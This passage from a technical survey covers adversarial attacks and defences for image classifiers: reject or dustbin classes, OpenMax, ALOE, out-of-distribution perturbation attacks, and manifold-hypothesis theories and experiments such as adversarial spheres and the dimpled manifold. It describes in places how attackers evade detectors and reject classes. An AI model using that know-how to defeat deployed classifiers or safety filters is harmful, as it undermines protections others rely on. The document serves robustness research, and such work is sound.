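Abbasi and colleagues' first source of images for the extra class was an existing dataset of unfamiliar images. They ran an ordinary classifier on each candidate dataset and counted how many images received each label. They preferred a dataset whose images spread evenly over the known classes, since it presumably surrounds all of them. A CIFAR-10 classifier put most photographs of house numbers into only five of its ten classes. It spread images more evenly when run on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 other kinds of object, so they chose CIFAR-100 and removed the categories that overlapped with CIFAR-10.

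The second source was blends, each made by averaging a training image pixel by pixel with its nearest neighbour from another class, as measured in the network's last convolutional layer. A blend should lie near the boundary between the two classes, where many adversarial examples also lie. For CIFAR-10, the training set contained 50,000 ordinary images, 15,000 unfamiliar images and 15,000 blends.

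They then tested the network on adversarial examples made against a separate, undefended network:

| Images in the dustbin class | Clean CIFAR-10 images rejected | CIFAR-100 images rejected | FGSM images mislabelled | Carlini-Wagner images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dustbin class | – | – | 63.84% | 57.50% |
| Attack images (repeated FGSM steps) | 0.10% | 0.82% | 0.00% | 54.00% |
| Blends | 1.55% | 5.00% | 54.09% | 43.50% |
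| CIFAR-100 | 5.69% | 95.36% | 31.29% | 35.00% |
| CIFAR-100 and blends | 8.74% | 96.21% | 25.39% | 21.50% |

Training on attack images again worked perfectly against FGSM and hardly at all against a different attack. The network trained on both unfamiliar images and blends was much less specialised, although its training included no attack images. However, it rejected nearly 9% of clean images, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 90.53% to 86.65%.

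Adding the dustbin class did almost no harm on MNIST, but the results cast doubt on the reason for using unfamiliar images. A dustbin class filled only with printed letters rejected 99.96% of new letters but just 5.99% of the Carlini-Wagner images. One filled only with blends rejected 55% of those images, and using both letters and blends raised this to 77.49%. Letters look quite unlike digits, so a network can learn to reject them without learning anything about an adversarial 3, which looks almost exactly like an ordinary 3.

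All of these attacks were black-box. For the white-box case, Abbasi and colleagues moved images in the directions given by standard attacks and found that the images landed in the dustbin more often than in a wrong class. They concluded that white-box attacks become harder, but they did not test an attacker who deliberately avoids the dustbin. Carlini and Wagner had used that kind of attack against Grosse's outlier class a year earlier.

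### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduces OpenMax, which adds an unknown class to an existing network without training on unknown images. OpenMax checks whether an input's logits are typical of the class the network chose.

For each class $i$, OpenMax first averages the logit vectors of the training images that the network labels correctly. Call this mean $\mu_i$. It then takes the images furthest from the mean and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to their distances. The fitted curve rises from 0 to 1 as the distance $d$ becomes too large for the class:

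$$F_i(d) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left(\frac{d - t_i}{s_i}\right)^{k_i}\right) \quad \text{for } d > t_i$$

where $t_i$, $s_i$ and $k_i$ are the fitted shift, scale and shape. For a new input, OpenMax reduces each leading logit according to this curve and gives what it removes to the unknown class:

$$w_i = 1 - r_i\, F_i\big(\|Z(x) - \mu_i\|\big), \qquad \hat{Z}_i = w_i Z(x)_i, \qquad \hat{Z}_{C+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{C} (1 - w_i)\, Z(x)_i$$

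The weight $r_i$ is at or near 1 for the class with the largest logit, decreases for lower-ranked classes, and is 0 for all but the top few. A softmax over the C + 1 revised logits gives the probabilities.

Suppose the logits are 5, 2 and 0, and OpenMax adjusts only the first, with $r_1 = 1$. If the input is so far from the first class's mean that $F_1 = 0.9$, the revised logits are 0.5, 2 and 0, and the unknown class gets a logit of 4.5 and a probability of about 0.90. If the input is close to the mean and $F_1 = 0.1$, the first class keeps a logit of 4.5 and has a probability of about 0.90.

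The number of distant images used in the fit controls how readily OpenMax rejects an image. Bendale and Boult got the best results with 20. With larger numbers, OpenMax caught more fooling images and more images of unknown classes, but also rejected more of the real images.

This check could catch a careless attack that raises one logit and leaves the others in an unusual combination. However, the distance to $\mu_i$ is a smooth function of the input, so an attacker who knows about OpenMax can add that distance to the loss and minimise it too. *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (Shao et al., 2020) reports that methods for recognising unknown classes fail on adversarial images, and that defences against adversarial images fail to recognise unknown classes because their designers assumed every input belongs to a known one.

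### The obstacle of coverage

Even without an attacker, an extra class trained on some unfamiliar images may fail to catch many others. Abbasi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with a dustbin class made up of blended images and small ImageNet pictures. It rejected 98.35% of other pictures from the same ImageNet collection and 99.99% of images from LSUN, a dataset of scenes not used in training, but only 16.25% of house-number images. OpenMax, at a setting that accepted 90% of ordinary images, rejected 62.40% of the house-number images.

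Gaps like this are likely because an image has too many pixel values to surround with outliers. Suppose a defender places one outlier for every combination of "brighter" and "darker" across an image's pixel values. An image with two pixel values needs 4 outliers, and each additional pixel value doubles the number. The 30,000 images in the CIFAR-10 dustbin would be enough for 14 pixel values, which need 16,384, but not for 15, which need 32,768. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and would need about $10^{925}$ outliers.

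Comparing angles leads to a similar conclusion. If 30,000 outliers lay in random directions from an image, the one closest in direction to a given attack would typically still be about 86 degrees away from it, almost a right angle.

This count implies that almost all of the protection has to come from generalisation, since the outliers cover almost none of the input space. An extra class could still work, because networks do generalise and natural images do not vary freely in all 3,072 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 dustbin, for example, rejected 92.29% of house numbers without having seen any in training.

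### Attacks that start from an unfamiliar image

So far the attacker has started from an image of a known class. Someone trying to fool a traffic-sign reader could also start from a shop logo, where the only correct response is to reject the image. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) studied this attack on 11 networks in *Better the Devil you Know*. They perturbed out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the training data, until the classifier assigned them to a chosen class.

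In the CIFAR-10 example, unmodified outliers received an average confidence of 0.53, low enough for a confidence threshold to be useful. After the perturbation, the network classified them as cats with a confidence of 1.00. Two detectors that rely on such thresholds caught nearly 85% of unmodified outliers but missed up to 99.8% of perturbed ones. The attack also worked on a commercial content-moderation service.

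Robustly trained classifiers did worse here than against ordinary adversarial examples. The attacker reached the chosen class up to four times as often when starting from an outlier. This makes sense because adversarial training keeps a network's labels stable around the training images, but not around unrelated images such as shop logos. When Sehwag and colleagues added a small number of perturbed outliers to the training, robustness improved, even for outlier datasets they had left out.

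Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, developed that remedy into a method called ALOE. They started from Outlier Exposure, a 2018 method that trains a classifier to give every class the same probability for outliers, then rejects inputs whose highest probability is below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a ten-step attack with an L∞ budget of just 1/255 raised the share of outliers that Outlier Exposure accepted by 95.52 percentage points.

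ALOE perturbs both kinds of training image in the worst way that PGD can find. With $x$ for an ordinary image, $\tilde{x}$ for an outlier and $u$ for a target that gives each of the C classes a probability of $1/C$, it minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\tilde{x} + \delta, u)$$

The first sum is ordinary adversarial training. The second applies the same training to outliers, weighted by λ, and replacing $u$ with the label C + 1 would adapt it to an extra class. Under attack, ALOE improved the area under the ROC curve by 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.59% on CIFAR-100. These gains are large but were measured only against particular attacks, whereas certified reject classes have proven guarantees.

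ALOE also has a different aim from a detector of adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues treat a slightly altered photograph of a cat as still belonging to a known class, so their ideal system labels it a cat, whereas Grosse's rejects it. Training on perturbed outliers therefore helps the system reject unfamiliar images that have been altered to pass as familiar ones, but handling altered images of known classes is left to adversarial training, with all its limits.

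### Robust detection in 2025 and 2026

Most developers of out-of-distribution detectors still test them on untampered images. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) examines 16 detectors that attach to an already trained classifier, and criticises most earlier studies for presenting such detectors as ready for the real world while neglecting adversarial examples. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2025) attacked two simple and strong scores, the highest softmax probability and the highest logit. They used gradients both to make new categories look familiar and to make familiar ones look new.

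Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of the extra class in *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*. They worked out how each of seven attacks on image classifiers and one on text classifiers fails against a network with a "none of the above" class. They then adapted all eight attacks to avoid these failures, and found that adding the class does not by itself solve the problem of evasion. They released the adapted attacks so that anyone proposing another such class can test it against them.

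## Why adversarial inputs were thought to lie off the image manifold

Training an extra class requires examples of inputs to reject, and no collection of them covers the space of possible images. A manifold test needs only natural images, so it doesn't depend on examples of any particular attack, but it works only if adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural images. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists the idea that they do among the common hypotheses about why adversarial examples exist, and notes that researchers had reached no consensus.

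### The manifold hypothesis and intrinsic dimension

Almost every combination of pixel values looks like static. Photographs vary in far fewer ways, such as when the object turns, the light dims or the camera moves. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images therefore lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. *Adversarial Examples* describes a version in which each class has its own manifold. Moving along the manifold of 7s rotates or shifts the 7, while moving to another manifold can change the digit.

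The intrinsic dimension of a surface is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point and stay on the surface. The ambient dimension is the dimension of the space around it. The surface of the Earth, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 2 and an ambient dimension of 3. One can estimate the intrinsic dimension of an image dataset from the distances between neighbouring images, because on a surface with $d$ dimensions, doubling the radius around an image multiplies the number of neighbours within it by about $2^d$.

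Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared three estimators:

| Images | Pixel values | Local principal components | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
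| ImageNet dogs and churches, 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

The estimates for CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of more than three, and some estimators give MNIST more dimensions than CIFAR-10, while others give it fewer. But all the estimates are far below the number of pixel values, and they hardly change when the photographs have 25 times as many pixels.

A flat subspace needs more dimensions than a curved surface to hold the same images, because it has to contain all the bends in the surface. A circle, for example, has one intrinsic dimension but only fits in a plane, which has two. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 98 principal components account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%. For MNIST the numbers are 86 and 153.

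At each image, the tangent directions run along the surface, so a small step in one of them gives another plausible image. The normal directions are perpendicular to the surface and lead away from it. If the CIFAR-10 manifold has 30 dimensions, each image has 30 tangent directions and 3,042 normal ones. A random perturbation would have about 1% of its squared length in the tangent directions, so it would almost certainly leave the surface. But attackers follow the classifier's gradient rather than a random direction, and the gradient could favour either kind of direction.

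### Feinman's argument

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, cite an experiment in which Gardner and colleagues changed an image's true label by moving it carefully along the manifold. An adversarial perturbation changes the classifier's label but not what a person sees, so Feinman and colleagues infer that it must push the image off the manifold. They call this an intuition and adopt the conclusion as an assumption.

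Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a 3 as an 8. Feinman and colleagues distinguish three places where the altered image could land, all of them off the manifold:

1. It is far from the manifold of 8s.
2. It is near the manifold of 8s but far from the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where its label changes. This can happen if the manifold of 8s curves around a pocket and the image lies inside it.
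3. It is near both the manifold of 8s and the decision boundary.

The first case is the easiest to detect, because the classifier labels the image an 8 although it is unlike the 8s in the training data. Feinman and colleagues built a density detector for this case and added a measure of the network's uncertainty to help when the image is close to the wrong manifold. The pocket case is especially difficult, because the image is close to real 8s and far from the boundary, and a classifier is usually less certain near the boundary.

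The assumption rules out altered images that stay on the manifold. It depends on the inference that a change must leave the manifold if it changes nothing meaningful. Gardner's experiment shows that some movements along the manifold change what an image depicts, but the inference requires that all of them do. A cat photographed a moment later, or in slightly dimmer light, is still a cat, and the new photograph is just as natural as the old one. If the classifier gets the new photograph wrong, an attacker can use it without leaving the manifold.

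*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) calls adversarial inputs on the image manifold "natural adversarial attacks" and considers them impossible to avoid, since every classifier makes some errors on natural images. It also explains why off-manifold attacks may be easier. The decision boundary extends beyond the training data, so an image can be far from the boundary along the manifold but close to it in a direction perpendicular to the manifold.

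Haldar and colleagues state a condition that would make Feinman's step valid. If a classifier's boundary matches the human one everywhere on the manifold, any on-manifold change that fools the classifier also fools a person, so an attack that people don't notice has to leave the manifold. They expect a classifier with enough training data to come reasonably close to this. The argument therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the geometry of images. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports successful attacks that stay approximately on the manifold and concludes that the off-manifold assumption "may not be a perfect hypothesis".

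### A linear example

A linear classifier shows how off-manifold weakness can arise and how much a manifold test could help. Suppose that the data lie in a flat subspace with $k$ dimensions, inside a space with $n$ dimensions. The classifier computes a score $s(x) = w \cdot x$ and chooses between two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, by the sign of the score. With a loss $\ell$ that depends on $y\,s(x)$, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

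$$\Delta w = -\eta \sum_i \ell'\big(y_i\, s(x_i)\big)\, y_i\, x_i$$

where η is the step size. The change is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, which all lie in the subspace. Training therefore adjusts only $w_\parallel$, the part of $w$ inside the subspace. The part outside, $w_\perp$, keeps its random initial values. These leftover weights don't affect accuracy on clean data, because $w_\perp \cdot x = 0$ for every $x$ in the subspace, but they do affect the score of an input that leaves it.

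Take $n = 3{,}072$ and $k = 30$. Suppose that $w_\parallel$ has a norm of 1 after training, and that each of the 3,042 weights outside the subspace started with a size of 0.05. Then

$$\|w_\perp\| = 0.05\sqrt{3042} \approx 2.76, \qquad \|w\| = \sqrt{1^2 + 2.76^2} \approx 2.93$$

The L2 distance from an input to the boundary is its score divided by the norm of the weights the attacker can exploit. For an input with a score of 1, that distance is 1/2.93 ≈ 0.34 if the attacker can move in any direction, but 1 if the attacker has to stay in the subspace.

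A perfect manifold test would reject every input outside the subspace, which would increase the distance the attacker has to cover from 0.34 to 1. The test could not raise the distance further, because 1 is the on-manifold distance, which depends entirely on the classifier. An attacker with a budget above 1 could still fool the classifier with an input inside the subspace, which the test would accept.

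A realistic test would achieve less, because natural images lie near the manifold rather than exactly on it, so the test has to tolerate small deviations. If it accepts inputs up to 0.1 from the subspace, the attacker can move 0.1 against $w_\perp$, which lowers the score by 0.28. The attacker then needs to move only 0.72 within the subspace, and the total distance falls from 1 to 0.73.

The owner could also remove the leftover weights by starting with smaller ones or by using weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. If $w_\parallel$ stayed the same, this would raise the distance to nearly 1 without rejecting any inputs.

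### Pockets, tilted boundaries and codimension

Researchers have given several accounts of why the boundary passes so close to natural images. In the earliest, Szegedy and colleagues (2014) proposed that the input space contains many small pockets of adversarial inputs. As Feinman and colleagues summarise it, random sampling would rarely land in a pocket, but the pockets are so densely distributed that every image is close to a vast number of adversarial points. This account does not depend on a manifold, since the pockets could lie on or off it.

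Tanay and Griffin (2016) argued that Goodfellow's linear explanation was not sufficient. They proposed "boundary tilting" instead, in which the boundary separates the classes but leans so far that it passes close to the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) summarises this as the boundary coming close along directions in which the data vary little.

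The effect of tilting is easy to calculate for two classes whose centres are each a distance $a$ from a boundary halfway between them. If the boundary tilts by an angle θ, the distance from each centre falls to

$$a \cos\theta$$

A tilt of 70 degrees leaves only 34% of the original distance. The leftover weights in the linear example have the same effect because they tilt the boundary by about 70 degrees from where $w_\parallel$ alone would put it. Tanay and Griffin give a different cause for the tilt. KDnuggets' *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018) attributes it to overfitting, using a linear classifier that separates MNIST 2s from 3s.

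*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) focused on codimension, the number of directions perpendicular to the data manifold. A tilt in one direction is enough to bring a boundary close to the data, but a high codimension gives the boundary many directions in which to come close. In the linear example, $\|w_\perp\|$ is 0.05 times the square root of the codimension, so the boundary would be 0.89 away at a codimension of 100, compared with 0.34 at 3,042. These distances assume that the initial weights are the same size at both codimensions, but common initialization methods use smaller weights when there are more inputs, which offsets much of the effect.

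Haldar and colleagues tested the effect of codimension by adding grey borders to MNIST digits. The borders carry no information and leave the distances between images unchanged. As the borders grew wider, the L2 perturbation needed to fool the network shrank and then levelled off. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. All were about 99% accurate, but those trained at higher resolutions were more vulnerable to PGD with an L∞ budget. The second result is harder to interpret, because an image with 25 times as many pixels can move five times as far in L2 under the same L∞ budget.

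### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue that the decision boundary runs almost parallel to the image manifold and very close to it, rather than standing like a wall between two clusters of images, as is usually assumed. In their model, the manifold is like a horizontal sheet with pictures of cats and guacamole scattered over it. The boundary is a second sheet that dips slightly below the cats and rises slightly above the guacamole. An attacker can therefore make the classifier label a cat as guacamole by moving the image a tiny distance downwards, off the manifold, without bringing it close to any real picture of guacamole.

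Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the first, which they call the clinging phase, training moves the decision boundary closer to the image manifold. Suppose the boundary starts well above the manifold in some region, so that the network labels everything there as guacamole. Training pulls the boundary down at the cat images and leaves it alone at the guacamole images. Where the boundary starts below the manifold, training pushes it up at the guacamole images. In the slower dimpling phase, training makes shallow dents in the boundary that put each image on the correct side.

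As a ResNet-50 network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from the test images to the decision boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the two phases, but the measurement can't show the boundary's shape.

The model also explains why adversarial perturbations are small and look like noise. A network can use shallow dimples if its output changes steeply in directions perpendicular to the image manifold, but then a small step in such a direction changes the label. That step is perpendicular to the direction of real guacamole pictures, so it doesn't make the cat look green or mushy.

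Shamir and colleagues applied the same picture to an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019). As *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes it, a network trained only on adversarial images, with the wrong labels the attack produced, still does well on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that images contain "non-robust features", patterns people don't notice that predict the label.

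Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose the first network's boundary lies a distance $h$ below the cat images, and the attack moves each image down by $2h$. A second network learns to classify the shifted images as guacamole, so it places its boundary a distance $h$ above them. That boundary is also $h$ below the original images, so the second network labels ordinary cats correctly. Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary.

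*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that explanations based on the manifold hypothesis cannot be complete, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold in 2019. Shamir and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold, but these were further from the original images and visibly different from them. The objection therefore limits what the model explains but does not refute it.

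The longer distance is also weaker evidence than it seems, because restricting an attacker to any small set of directions makes the attack harder. In the linear example, an attacker restricted to 30 random directions would typically have to move a distance of about 3.5, compared with 1 in the 30 directions of the data. So the classifier is less robust along the directions of the data than along 30 typical directions, even though its closest adversarial examples lie mostly outside the data.

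Shamir and colleagues leave open why attacks transfer between networks. Leftover weights can't explain transfer, because two networks that start from different random weights have unrelated leftover weights. In the linear example, moving an input 0.36 against one network's $w_\perp$ lowers that network's score by 1, but typically changes another network's score by only about 0.02. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, did construct adversarial examples that don't transfer and don't contain the non-robust features that a second network could learn from. But many ordinary attacks do transfer, so they must exploit something the networks share.

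### Theorems for trained networks

Melamed and colleagues extended the linear argument to networks with two layers. Each of the $m$ neurons in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The second layer, which stays fixed during training, combines these outputs into a score $N(x)$. If the training data lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, the first-layer weights outside it again keep their initial values. For an input $x$ in the subspace that activates $a$ of the neurons, Melamed and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

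$$\|\nabla_\perp N(x)\| \geq \sqrt{\frac{a}{m} \cdot \frac{n-k}{2n}}$$

where $\nabla_\perp N(x)$ is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace. With $n = 3{,}072$, $k = 30$ and half of the neurons active, the bound is about 0.5.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the gradient may change as the input moves. A second theorem therefore shows that, with high probability, there is a perpendicular direction in which a perturbation can flip the label. The direction is the same for every input in the subspace. The length needed is at most

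$$8\sqrt{2}\; |N(x)| \cdot \frac{m}{b} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-k}}$$

where $b$ is the number of active neurons that push the score towards the opposite label.

This second theorem has little bearing on networks of realistic size, because it requires $n - k \geq 32(m-1)\log(m^2 n)$, which allows at most eight neurons for the CIFAR-10 numbers. If a quarter of the neurons count towards $b$, the perturbation could be as long as 45 times the score. Melamed and colleagues attribute the limit on the number of neurons to their proof technique and leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

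They also showed that smaller initial weights or weight decay reduce the perpendicular gradient. In experiments on MNIST images reduced to 32 principal components, dividing the initial first-layer weights by a constant made attacks perpendicular to the data much harder but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace. Both remedies therefore leave the network open to the attacks that a manifold test would miss.

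Haldar and colleagues object that this vulnerability disappears if training continues to convergence. Higher scores keep lowering the loss, so the learned weights keep growing while the leftover ones stay the same. If $w_\parallel$ grew from 1 to 10 in the linear example, the distance to the boundary would rise from 34% to 96% of the on-manifold distance.

In their own theorem, the vulnerability has a different source. They assume that the training data form clusters and that each cluster has its own random shift, partly in directions perpendicular to the manifold. The model learns to use these shifts during training, so its weights outside the manifold still matter at convergence.

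As the codimension grows, the L∞ size of the off-manifold attack shrinks towards 0, because the attack can spread over more pixels. But its L2 size levels off, and Haldar and colleagues note that their limit for on-manifold attacks is comparable or slightly smaller. Both limits are upper bounds, so they don't show which attack is smaller. The theorem therefore gives no clear reason to expect that forcing an attacker onto the manifold would require a larger attack in L2.

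### Useful features and high resolution

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, note that reducing images to their principal components hasn't made networks robust, which suggests that spare dimensions aren't the only problem. They propose that some directions in which the data vary little are useful for classification. For example, wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies less and separates the rest.

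Gradient descent learns such low-variance features slowly because its step size has to be small enough for the directions in which the loss is most curved, which are those in which the data vary most. The boundary can therefore separate the training data long before it makes full use of the beak. Unlike the useless leftover weights in the linear example, the off-manifold weights here are useful, but training has not finished learning them. Second-order optimisers, which adjust for curvature, made the networks much more robust. The version published in 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, applies the explanation to image classification.

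Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues argue in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* that training with off-manifold adversarial examples improves robustness, while training with on-manifold ones improves generalisation.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that networks become more vulnerable as image resolution rises. On one dataset, as the resolution rose from 64 to 400, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool the network fell by a factor of about 15. But if 64 and 400 are side lengths in pixels, the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total L2 distance needed to fool the network rose by a factor of about 1.6. The networks became more vulnerable to faint changes spread over the whole image, but not to perturbations of a fixed L2 length. The paper leaves open whether the cause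 is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks themselves.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates that the CIFAR-10 images that a network confidently assigns to one class fill a region with about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while the images that people would recognise as that class fill a region with only about 20. A region as large as the network's comes close to almost every image, including images of other classes. On this account, most adversarial examples lie off the manifold because almost all of the network's region does, but some can lie on it.

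## Experiments on where adversarial inputs lie

The geometric theories explain why a classifier can be weak off the image manifold, but they don't settle whether an attacker has to go there. Arguments for manifold tests often run together three claims:

1. The inputs that common attacks produce lie off the manifold.
2. Every adversarial input lies off the manifold.
3. A detector can measure an input's distance from the manifold well enough to reject adversarial inputs and accept ordinary ones.

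Most experiments check only whether common attacks produce inputs off the manifold. This isn't enough for a defender, because an attacker who learns about the manifold test can switch to a different attack. The test works only if every adversarial input, or at least every one within the perturbation budget, lies off the manifold. The detector must also be able to measure an input's distance from the manifold without seeing the original image.

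### Errors on a sphere

Justin Gilmer and colleagues looked for adversarial inputs on a manifold that they knew exactly, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in a 500-dimensional space. Points on the inner sphere, of radius 1, form one class, and those on the outer sphere, of radius 1.3, form the other.

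The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere, and found no errors. They then ran a modified version of PGD, rescaling the point after each step to its original distance from the centre so that it stayed on its sphere and kept its correct label. This attack found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

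A simpler network shows how such an accurate classifier can have errors so close to typical points. It rotates the input to get coordinates $z_i$, computes $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$, and classifies the point as on the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It is right everywhere only if all 500 weights $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the weights were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so the weights that are too high and those that are too low cancel out. But an attacker can move the point towards the directions where the weights are too high. The same network learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points, so the errors were not inevitable.

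Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for any classifier on this dataset. If it mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The proof uses a known result about spheres: among regions of a given area, a cap around one pole leaves the other points furthest away on average. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area ends about 11 degrees from the pole. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the area is close to the equator, so a cap with 1% of it has to extend to within 6 degrees of the equator.

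An error rate of 1% therefore allows an average distance to the nearest error of only about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require reducing the error rate to about one in 600,000. A perfect manifold test would not detect these errors, because they lie exactly on the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues add that nothing distinguishes adversarial inputs from other errors on this dataset, since most errors of any kind are close to a correctly classified point.

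Images may behave differently from spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but has an average distance of 6.59 from them. This is possible because digits vary much more in a few directions than in the rest, while a sphere extends equally in all directions. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so its error rate alone can't explain why its errors were so close to the digits.

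The attack also found no errors on the spheres in spaces with fewer than 100 dimensions, and image datasets have estimated intrinsic dimensions of only 9 to 38. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, also object that the points are not images, so we can't tell whether a person would notice a given change. The spheres disprove the general rule that adversarial inputs must leave the manifold, but they give little idea of how often adversarial images stay on it.

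### Ordinary attacks on images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far ordinary attacks move images from the manifold. One of their datasets, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates at random. They attacked a classifier with an L∞ budget of 0.3, then searched for the image closest to each adversarial example among those the program could draw. The search nearly always led back to the original image, so the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold.

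They found the same on EMNIST's handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold with a flat surface through each image and its 50 nearest neighbours. Their explanation is that training makes the loss almost constant along the manifold. The gradient is then perpendicular to the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves it.

Neither measurement could serve as a detector, because both rely on the original image and a detector is given only the altered one. On FONTS, the search used the original's letter and typeface, and on EMNIST, the flat surface was centred on the original. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

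A perpendicular perturbation is also less remarkable than it sounds, because a random one would be nearly perpendicular too. Shamir and colleagues checked for this by comparing PGD perturbations with random ones. They approximated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it. The percentages below follow from the ratios they report:

| Dataset | Length along the manifold, random perturbation | Length along the manifold, PGD perturbation | Distance needed by an on-manifold attack, relative to ordinary PGD |
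|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14% | 27% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 18% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 15% | 18% | 5.7 times |

PGD stayed further from the manifold's directions than chance would predict only on CIFAR-10, and the difference was small. The distances in the last column should also be compared with chance. For a linear classifier, restricting the attacker to the same number of random directions would multiply the distance by about 7.0 on MNIST, 4.9 on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure in that column may also be too high, because the on-manifold attack took L2 steps of 1.2, ten times as long as the ordinary attack's, and could have overshot the nearest error.

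### On-manifold errors and test errors

Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold itself. For this they trained a generative model for each class, with an encoder that turns an image into a short code $z$ and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. The attack changes the code rather than the pixels:

$$\max_{\zeta} L\big(\text{dec}(z+\zeta),\, y\big) \quad \text{with } \|\zeta\|_\infty \leq 0.3$$

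Here $L$ is the classifier's loss on the decoded image. A decoder trained only on 8s should produce an 8 from any code, so the correct label should stay the same. The attack worked, although these adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were meaningful rather than noisy, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

The researchers then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more data, the classifier made fewer errors on the test set and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, like the mistakes a classifier makes on unmodified test images. Training on them also improved accuracy on clean images, which supports this conclusion.

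If a manifold test could stop the off-manifold attacks, which more data does not prevent, a defender could reduce the remaining ones by collecting more data. But the spheres experiments show that a low test error doesn't guarantee safety against an attacker who searches for errors. The evidence is also weaker for more complex images. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, most of the supposedly on-manifold examples looked unrealistic, so they probably weren't on the true manifold.

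### Squiggles

Kindermans and Staats avoided the problem of imperfect generative models by generating their own images with a program. Each 60-by-60-pixel image in their Squiggles datasets shows a curve, and the classifier has to tell whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version, 1,200 numbers define the curve as a sum of 300 waves. The program draws the image from these numbers and computes the correct label from the curve's geometry. An attacker can therefore search the true manifold by changing the numbers, and the program can check whether each change alters the correct label.

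They trained a standard network, ResNet-34, on 66 million images:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.75% |
| On the manifold, at the most effective of nine sizes | 94.8% |
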